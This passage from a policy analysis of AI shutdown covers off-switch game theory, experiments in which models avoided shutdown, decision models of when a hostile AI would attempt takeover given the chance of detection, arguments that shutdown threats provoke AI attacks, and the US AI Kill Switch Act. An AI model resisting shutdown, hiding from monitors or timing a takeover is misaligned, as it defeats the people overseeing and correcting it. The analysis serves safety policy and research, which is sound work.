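The AI may also not need the human's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot that could get the same information elsewhere might disable the switch, get the information and then decide. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn people's real preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related objection by Ryan Carey, that a robot with mistaken beliefs about people's values or rationality may resist correction even though it was designed to accept it.

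The most important objection here, from *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), is that the result assumes an AI that is already trying to do what people want, and building one is an unsolved problem. An emergency outage is meant for an AI that lacks this goal. The game is therefore useful for designing AIs that people would rarely need to stop by force, but it can't be used to predict how a hostile AI would behave.

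### Do such models support fears of catastrophe?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* finds a gap in the argument that AIs would resist being switched off because staying on helps with almost any goal. An AI may have several goals at once, including respect for people's wishes, and these may outweigh its reasons to stay on. A catastrophe would also hinder many goals. The argument therefore has to show that an AI would resist even when staying on would cause a catastrophe, which the usual versions don't do.

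The experimental evidence is also limited. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting once researchers explained exactly how to comply.

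Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the resistance. But the tests used models from 2025 doing harmless tasks, and an AI hiding its goals might also comply in a test.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also examines two mathematical arguments. Elliott Thornley proves that under certain conditions an AI will prevent its own shutdown whenever it prefers what would happen if it stayed on. One condition is that the AI cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the off switch. The paper's reply is that an urgent order to stop is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, so it should change what the AI expects to happen if it stays on. An AI that respects people's wishes would also care about disobeying them, much as a dog may drop food it wants to eat when told to.

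Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an AI is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. In some new situations, very few of those goals would favour shutting down. But AIs carry lessons over to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

These replies are good reasons to lower p, the probability that an AI is dangerous. They are much less reassuring to a government that already has strong evidence that a particular AI is dangerous, because an AI indifferent to people's wishes has no reason to obey an urgent order.

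The paper also warns that some remedies make AIs less useful. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained AIs in a simple game to be indifferent to how long they run. Such an AI chooses at random between a short game and a longer one, even if the longer one offers far more coins.

### An AI that is certain of its hostile goals

Suppose that an AI is certain of its goals, that they require taking control from people, and that it places no value on any lesser outcome. If it acts now, it succeeds with probability 0.1. If it waits until it is stronger and people don't detect it, it succeeds with probability 0.6. Both numbers are invented. Let q now be the chance that people detect it while it waits.

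Waiting succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − q), so the AI acts now if

0.1 > 0.6 × (1 − q),

which means that q is greater than 5/6.

| Chance of catching the AI (q) | Success if it acts now | Success if it waits | Its better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 60% | Wait |
| 50% | 10% | 30% | Wait |
| 75% | 10% | 15% | Wait |
| 95% | 10% | 3% | Act now |

As q rises to 5/6, the AI's chance of success falls from 60% to 10%, and it stays at 10% for higher values of q. Better detection never raises this chance, because it makes waiting less attractive without making an early attempt more likely to succeed. Above 5/6, the remaining way to reduce the danger is to make early attempts fail more often, for example by preparing a fast shutdown. If an early attempt succeeded only 5% of the time, the AI would keep waiting until q reached 11/12.

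Success is not the only thing that matters, because a failed attempt could also kill people. Call the cost of a failed attempt D, and assume that an AI caught while waiting does no harm. The expected loss is then

- 0.1 × L + 0.9 × D if the AI acts now, and
- (1 − q) × (0.6 × L + 0.4 × D) if it waits.

The table shows how much a failed attempt would have to cost before provoking it left people worse off, with L at $8,000 trillion. The last column converts that cost into deaths at $1 million each.

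| Detection improves to above 5/6 from | People are worse off if D exceeds | Equivalent in deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $2,300 trillion | 2.3 billion |
| 75% | $500 trillion | 500 million |
| 80% | $195 trillion | 195 million |

A large improvement in detection is therefore worth making even if it provokes the AI, unless a failed attempt would itself be a catastrophe. A small improvement could do harm if it is just enough to make the AI act. Around q = 5/6, the AI has a 10% chance of success whether it waits or acts, but acting raises the chance of a failed attempt from about 7% to 90%.

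In practice nobody knows q. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control. The AI would also have to guess q, and a wrong guess could lower its chance of success but never raise it. If q were really 30%, the AI would succeed 42% of the time by waiting. But if it believed q was 90%, it would act early and succeed only 10% of the time, and people would face a failed attempt much more often.

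### Does the threat of shutdown cause the attack?

So far we have assumed that the AI would attack and that only the timing was uncertain. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that expecting to be shut down gives an AI a reason to attack first. AI companies own their models and have a commercial reason to replace any whose goals differ even partly from theirs. If the AI resisted, courts, police and perhaps the army would support the company.

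They model the conflict with these payoffs, the AI's first and humanity's second:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Even an ordinary shutdown or retraining counts as an attack by people. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both sides attack, and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein add that threatening the AI with further penalties would not deter it, because it already expects the worst.

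We can test this argument by giving the AI in the earlier model the third choice of never attacking. Suppose running undisturbed is worth 70% as much to it as a successful takeover. If people shut down every misaligned AI they find, whether or not it is planning anything, never attacking is worth 0.7 × (1 − q). That is better for the AI than waiting to attack, and better than attacking now when q is below 6/7. Above 6/7, the AI attacks now, and the chance of a takeover rises from zero to 10%. Salib and Goldstein are right about an AI like this one, because the threat of shutdown creates a danger that would not otherwise exist.

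The result changes if people shut down only AIs that are preparing to attack. Staying quiet is then worth 0.7 whatever q is, and this AI never attacks. An emergency power limited to dangerous behaviour therefore gives an AI less reason to attack than a policy of replacing every AI whose goals are slightly wrong. False alarms reduce this difference, but they have to be very common to remove it. With q at 50%, waiting to attack is worth 0.3, so the AI stays quiet unless it thinks the chance of being shut down by mistake is above 57%.

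If service is restored after an outage, an AI that stays quiet would lose only a few days of operation, so it would have less to fear than from permanent deletion. But Salib and Goldstein warn that an AI disabled only temporarily may regroup and strike back, which gives each side a reason to disable the other permanently.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) finds that even a small risk of shutdown can lead an AI to attack. In one example, an AI earns one unit of reward each period, discounts future reward by 1% a period and faces a 1% chance of shutdown each period. Cooperating is worth about 50 units to the AI, while seizing control is worth 99 minus whatever it loses by attacking. It therefore attacks unless it would lose about 49 units or more.

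That conclusion depends heavily on assuming that takeovers always succeed. If they succeeded one time in ten, and failure left the AI with nothing, attacking would be worth only about 10 units and the AI would cooperate. Even if the attack itself caused the AI no losses, the AI would need a better than 51% chance of success to prefer attacking. A small risk of shutdown therefore gives an AI a reason to attack only if it is already likely to win.

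### Why the two sides might not make a deal

If fighting would do so much damage, we might expect people and the AI to negotiate. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of war. Suppose that each side has an even chance of winning and that war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. Each side can then expect to get 40% of the original total by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

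A bargain is hard to keep because the AI is getting stronger. In the early-action example, its chance of winning grows from 10% to 60%, so it could accept a small share today and demand a larger one later. People who foresee this have a reason to attack while they are still ahead, which gives an AI that expects the attack a reason to strike first. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous because they leave less room for gradual bargaining.

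A deal about an off switch is particularly hard to reach because once the AI accepts a working switch, it has less power to make people keep their side of it.

People could instead promise not to switch the AI off, but Salib and Goldstein doubt that this would work. People would have to give something up to make the promise, and they could break it later. The promise is also fragile in their model, where such a right can prevent conflict if the payoff from a one-sided attack is 5,000 but not if it is 3,999. They would rather give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides would gain more from years of trade than from a war.

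Goldstein's paper and his work with Salib are mainly about AIs of roughly human ability. A superintelligence might still fit their models if it needed something from people or could lose a fight with them. But if it could reliably defeat everyone with little loss to itself, it would have nothing to fear from a shutdown and perhaps nothing to gain from trade.

### A government that hesitates

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that in a nuclear standoff, a credible threat of retaliation makes a first strike less attractive. A cloud outage could deter an AI differently, by making its attack less likely to succeed.

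With the worked example's effectiveness of 0.2, an attack that would succeed 60% of the time without an outage would succeed 48% of the time with one. At these odds, an AI that valued a quiet existence 54% as much as a takeover would attack only if it thought the government was less than 50% likely to order the outage. A government that seemed unwilling to accept an outage, perhaps after public anger over a false alarm, could therefore prompt an attack that it might have deterred.

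Deterrence works only on AIs that value a quiet existence between 48% and 60% as much as a takeover. AIs that value it more wouldn't attack anyway. Those that value it less, including any AI that cares only about taking control, would attack even if an outage were certain. Within the range, deterrence is worth much more than the outage itself, because it prevents an attack with a 60% chance of success, while an outage during the attack would lower that chance by only 12 percentage points. Deterrence also avoids any loss of output, because the outage never happens.

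Backup systems that work without the cloud are a better signal of a government's resolve than outages ordered just to demonstrate it, which would be expensive. Backups make an outage less costly, so the AI has more reason to believe that the government would order one.

### An AI that makes itself essential

The more people rely on an AI, the more a shutdown costs them. If a week's outage stopped all production, instead of the tenth assumed in the worked example, C would be $2.25 trillion and the threshold would rise from 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 710.

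Dependence would raise the threshold to 1 in 10 only if the outage itself killed nearly 160 million people. It raises the threshold much more when the feared catastrophe is smaller. In the scenario where an AI locks Americans out of their infrastructure, L is $13.3 trillion, and an outage that stopped all production would raise the threshold from 1 in 12 (about 8%) to 85%.

People could come to depend on an AI without it planning this, because they adopt useful software without encouragement. Their growing dependence is therefore weak evidence that the AI is hostile. But dependence gives a hostile AI another reason to wait, since each year the AI could become stronger and people more reluctant to switch it off.

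Salib and Goldstein see a benefit in mutual dependence. Countries that trade heavily with each other are less likely to fight, and an AI that relied on people to maintain its data centres would lose their labour if it killed them. They think people could remain useful even to an AI that was better at every task, because its time would be worth more on some jobs than on others. This protection would disappear if the AI ran short of something people also need to survive, such as energy. The AI might then gain more from people's absence than from their work, even if they still depended on it.

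## Who may order an outage and who pays: the AI Kill Switch Act

The calculations so far have mostly assumed a single decision-maker who counts every cost and benefit. In practice a company or an official would decide, and each would bear only part of the consequences. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI company to shut down a model, but it would not authorise a general cloud outage.

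Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it, though by then he will be in the leadership of a Democratic House. Competing bills include the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write standards for controlling AI agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act (McEachran, *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, 2026).

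### Which companies and which events

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update these definitions every year.

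The revenue test, read literally, could miss the newest models. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model had no revenue in 2025. CISA could fix this in its rules. A policy framework that Anthropic published in June avoids the problem by counting a company's total AI revenue or its research spending, as Quartz (2026) reports.

Each covered company would have to maintain the ability to stop its AI from running, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. There are four kinds:

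- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down
- unintended behaviour by the AI that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the AI of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last kind has no minimum level of harm. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire database in April. The same act by a covered system might count as a loss of control, although it would be nowhere near a catastrophe.

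The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. Lieu could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents left when they reached the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The 15-day reporting deadline is also long, given that the attack lasted less than three days.

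### How an order would work

The Secretary would act through CISA's director and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. If the Secretary determines that a covered incident "has occurred", the company must take whatever action the Secretary orders, which must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company must also keep the model's weights and activity records, tell users what is happening and confirm that it has obeyed. CISA then checks this, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

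A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer in that time, the request counts as refused. The order stays in force in the meantime. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The fine for disobeying an order is up to $20 million a day, which is small for the largest developers. FutureSearch forecast that Anthropic would earn $93 billion a year, or about $255 million a day. If an order stopped most of the sales of a company that size, paying the fine would be much cheaper than obeying. But the Attorney General could also sue, and few companies would want to defy an emergency order in public.

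Lieu says the power is for models that pose a catastrophic risk and that the government would shut a model down "only when nothing less will do". The Act's text contains neither condition, though a court might read something similar into the word "proportionate".

The bill requires officials to weigh outage costs, C in the break-even formula, only to a limited extent. When CISA writes its rules, it has to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It also has to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version. When the Secretary orders a shutdown, the order has to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't tell the Secretary to compare the incident with the harm from the shutdown.

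### Why the bill stops short of the cloud

A cloud company could fall under the bill if it sells access to a powerful model. Amazon, for example, sells other developers' models through its cloud, so the Secretary might be able to order it to stop offering one. A cloud company that only rents out machines, without knowing which AI a customer runs on them, would not be covered. The bill's listed measures all concern the AI system, and none would let the Secretary switch off a hospital's records.

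The bill therefore covers roughly the second and third steps of the ladder that Colgan and colleagues describe, which are disconnecting a model and shutting it down. It does not cover the later steps, which involve data centres, networks and electricity. This limit is sensible while the AI is still on its developer's machines, but not once it has copied itself elsewhere.

### The draft that Anthropic circulated

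On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft also covers shutdowns of individual models, but its standard is much stricter. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe its main terms.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
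| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
| What the government needs to show | An incident has occurred | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| Causes covered | Any of the four kinds of incident | A bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control |
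| Harm from the shutdown | CISA considers it when writing rules | The court has to consider it in each case |
| Other agencies' powers | Unchanged | No other agency may suspend a model |

The court would decide "without deference" to the government's experts. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft requires the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it running. A judge would already have considered the harm from leaving it running when deciding whether the risk was large enough. But the draft doesn't require the judge to accept weaker evidence when far more is at stake, which is the main point of the break-even formula.

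After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law.

### Turning the standards into probabilities

Neither text gives a probability, so any conversion to one is rough. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. A judge who read "imminent risk" strictly might require the catastrophe itself to be more likely than not, so p would have to be above 1 in 2. A more lenient judge might accept a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe as an imminent risk. If that judge were only just over half convinced that the chance was that high, p could be as low as 1 in 20.

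Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary has to conclude only that an incident has happened. Suppose the Secretary is just over half sure that an AI hid something from its monitors, and that 1 in 1,000 AIs that do this would go on to kill everyone. Then p, the probability that this AI would go on to kill everyone, is about 1 in 2,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and p changes in proportion to it. If the true figure were 1 in a million, p would be about 1 in 2 million.

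| Standard | Rough probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's draft, strict judge | 1 in 2 |
| Anthropic's draft, lenient judge | 1 in 20 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, on the invented figure | 1 in 2,000 |
| Break-even for a week without the cloud | 1 in 7,000 |
| Break-even for a narrow shutdown | 1 in 150,000 |

Both bills are about individual models, so the last row is the fairer comparison. It uses the earlier example of a narrow shutdown, which costs $10 billion and has an e of 0.19. If the feared catastrophe is extinction, then by the formula Anthropic's draft is far too strict. At a p of 1 in 100, both judges would refuse the order, and refusing would have an expected cost of about $15 trillion.

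The draft looks much better for smaller catastrophes. For a $10 billion shutdown, a threshold of 1 in 2 is right if the catastrophe would cost about $105 billion, and 1 in 20 is right if it would cost about $1 trillion. At the draft's minimum of $1 billion in damage, the same shutdown would not be worthwhile even if the danger were certain, so the judge would have good reason to weigh the order's costs.

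Delay is a bigger weakness than the standard itself. If p is 1 in 100 and the AI would take a week on average to act, the rule for investigating first gives investigators only about seven minutes before a narrow shutdown becomes the better choice. No court could hold a hearing in that time. The AI Kill Switch Act handles this better because the company obeys first and appeals afterwards.

### Why a court might ask for more than the formula does

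The formula takes the probability p as given, but in a real case the government seeking the order would supply it. If the law allowed a shutdown at 1 in 150,000, an official could justify almost any order by asserting a slightly higher number, and no judge could tell whether it was correct. Courts ask for evidence that the other side can examine, such as logs that show the AI hiding its actions. Although this requirement would block some orders against real dangers, it would also block orders based on invented ones.

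The government may also have other motives. Anthropic argued in court that the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label and the president's instruction to agencies to stop using its technology were retaliation for its public criticism. On 26 March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked these measures as probably unlawful, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The firm's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) lists a later ruling that struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting. The formula leaves out the harm done when a government can punish its critics by switching off their products, which would be hard to quantify.

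American courts sometimes use reasoning similar to the formula. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is the break-even rule with e set to 1. But Hand was deciding a case about a barge that had already broken loose and sunk, so the court knew what had happened and roughly what it had cost.

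A law could combine the two approaches by requiring stronger justification for longer or broader shutdowns. Weak evidence might justify pausing one model for three days, while a month's shutdown might need a judge's approval. This follows the formula in one respect, since an outage that causes smaller losses has a lower break-even probability. It also limits the damage an official can do with a bad guess.

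### A company that waits too long

Suppose that a developer is deciding whether to shut down its own AI, at a total cost of $10 billion. It would lose $2 billion of that, slightly more than a week's revenue at Anthropic's forecast rate, and its customers would lose the rest. Suppose also that the company is worth $1 trillion, which is the most its shareholders can lose in any catastrophe. Its own break-even probability is then

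2 / (0.19 × 1,000) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1 in 95. For the world as a whole it is 1 in 150,000, so the company would wait until the danger was about 1,600 times likelier than necessary. Its managers would not want to die either, which should make them more careful than this. But O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list several pressures in the other direction: damage to the company's reputation, lost revenue, legal risk and the fear that less careful competitors will get ahead.

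They also expect withdrawals to get harder as more customers depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it posted offensive messages, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Few people had built anything on either model by then.

PG&E had the opposite incentive, since wildfire penalties could cost it far more than the revenue it lost in shutoffs. A company's threshold matches the public's when the company bears the same share of both losses. For a catastrophe that would cost $500 billion, the public's threshold is about 1 in 10, and the developer still bears a fifth of the shutdown's cost.

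| Share of the catastrophe that the developer pays for | Developer's threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | about 1 in 2 |
| 20% | about 1 in 10 |
| 100% | about 1 in 48 |

Making developers liable for everything could therefore lead to too many shutdowns, unless they also had to pay for their customers' losses. Liability stops working once the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A fifth of the worked example's $8,000 trillion would be $1,600 trillion, which no company or insurer could cover. Insurance can increase the amount available, but Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* that it should complement clear liability, not replace it. Courts could instead make companies pay for near misses, when the company still exists and has money. Someone outside the company would still need the power to order a shutdown for the largest dangers.

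### An official who fears the wrong mistake

Officials can lose their jobs for ordering an unnecessary shutdown or for failing to prevent a catastrophe, though they don't pay for the damage from either. Suppose that an official expects 50 times as much blame for a catastrophe as for an unnecessary shutdown, and would be blamed for the catastrophe even if a shutdown had failed to stop it. With an e of 0.19, the official would order a shutdown only if p were above about 1 in 10. The catastrophe in the worked example is 800,000 times as bad as the narrow shutdown, but it can't do 800,000 times as much damage to an official's career, and after an extinction nobody would be left to assign blame.

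Officials can also be biased toward ordering a shutdown. Soon after a serious AI incident, the public might forgive repeated false alarms but not a missed attack. An official who orders a shutdown can always say that it prevented a disaster, because nobody can see what the AI would have done otherwise.

If the company keeps the weights and activity logs under the bill's rules on records, investigators can study the AI afterwards, much as PG&E's crews inspect power lines after a shutoff. An independent body could then publish its findings on every order, and on alarms where the official decided to wait. The bill requires only a report to Congress on the orders, so an official who wrongly does nothing would face less scrutiny than one who orders an outage.

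### Compensation, time limits and advance agreements

The bill offers no compensation. Paying the developer would do little to make it act sooner. If the government covered half of the $2 billion, the company's threshold in the extinction case would fall only from 1 in 95 to 1 in 190. Compensating customers seems more useful. A hospital that expected to be paid back would have less reason to demand an exemption, and officials would have to find the money in the government's budget, so they could not ignore C. The government might also pay the developer if an investigation later found no real danger, but paying a developer whose carelessness caused the incident would reward that carelessness.

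Orders under the bill have no expiry date. The Secretary could take up to a week to answer a company's request for reconsideration, so a short shutdown might end before an answer was due. An unanswered request counts as refused, so the government can also continue a longer shutdown without responding. An automatic expiry like the one Rasser proposes would force officials to justify each extension.

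Advance agreements would reduce both the cost of an outage and disputes over it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers write restrictions and shutdowns into customers' contracts, decide beforehand what will trigger them and arrange fallbacks. Even customers exempt from some restrictions would need a fallback. In one of the scenarios, a developer limits how often people can use a model but exempts a list of approved users, including emergency services and energy companies. In another, attackers have bypassed the model's safeguards, and the developer considers keeping approved users online but cuts them off too because the attackers could hack into their accounts.

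These measures depend on the developer controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues say the measures are largely unenforceable once anyone can download the weights.

### Could someone misuse the switch?

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, calls the required switch a backdoor that attackers would try to exploit. The Clipper Chip was a US government encryption chip from 1993 with built-in access for the authorities, and researchers found a serious flaw in it within a year. The article concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since the chip put private messages at risk, while a shutdown switch could disable AI services. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also warns of new dangers to critical infrastructure.

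Lieu replies that factories, subways and power grids already have emergency switches. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers that their competitors can't.

The word "backdoor" exaggerates what the bill requires. The company would keep control of the switch, and the government could give the company orders. Anthropic could already switch off its models in June, as can any company that runs a model on its own machines. But a fast, well-rehearsed switch is also a better target for hackers. If it gave them a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion shutdown, the expected cost would be $100 million a year. A switch that also halved the chance of an AI incident as costly as the CrowdStrike outage would then be worth having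 only if such incidents would otherwise happen more than about once every 27 years. The risk from hackers barely matters compared with extinction, unless an attack on the switch could itself cause a catastrophe.

Abuse by the government is the more serious objection, because the Secretary can act without a judge and any appeal comes afterwards. CyberScoop adds that foreign governments may not want AI that Washington can order shut off. Supporters reply that the government already has this power but no proper rules for using it. Lieu calls the Commerce order in June an improvised use of "a blunt trade instrument", and Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a similar complaint from Rozenshtein. That is a good argument for having a law, but this bill would leave export controls in place, so an administration that disliked its conditions could use them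 again. Anthropic's draft seems designed to prevent that.

A shutdown could also take tools away from people defending against an attack, as the June order did when organisations lost access to Mythos. The bill lets the Secretary suspend only suspicious accounts, so defenders could stay online, but it doesn't require this. CISA could require companies to keep a list of hospitals and security teams that would lose access last, but attackers would then have more reason to break into those accounts.
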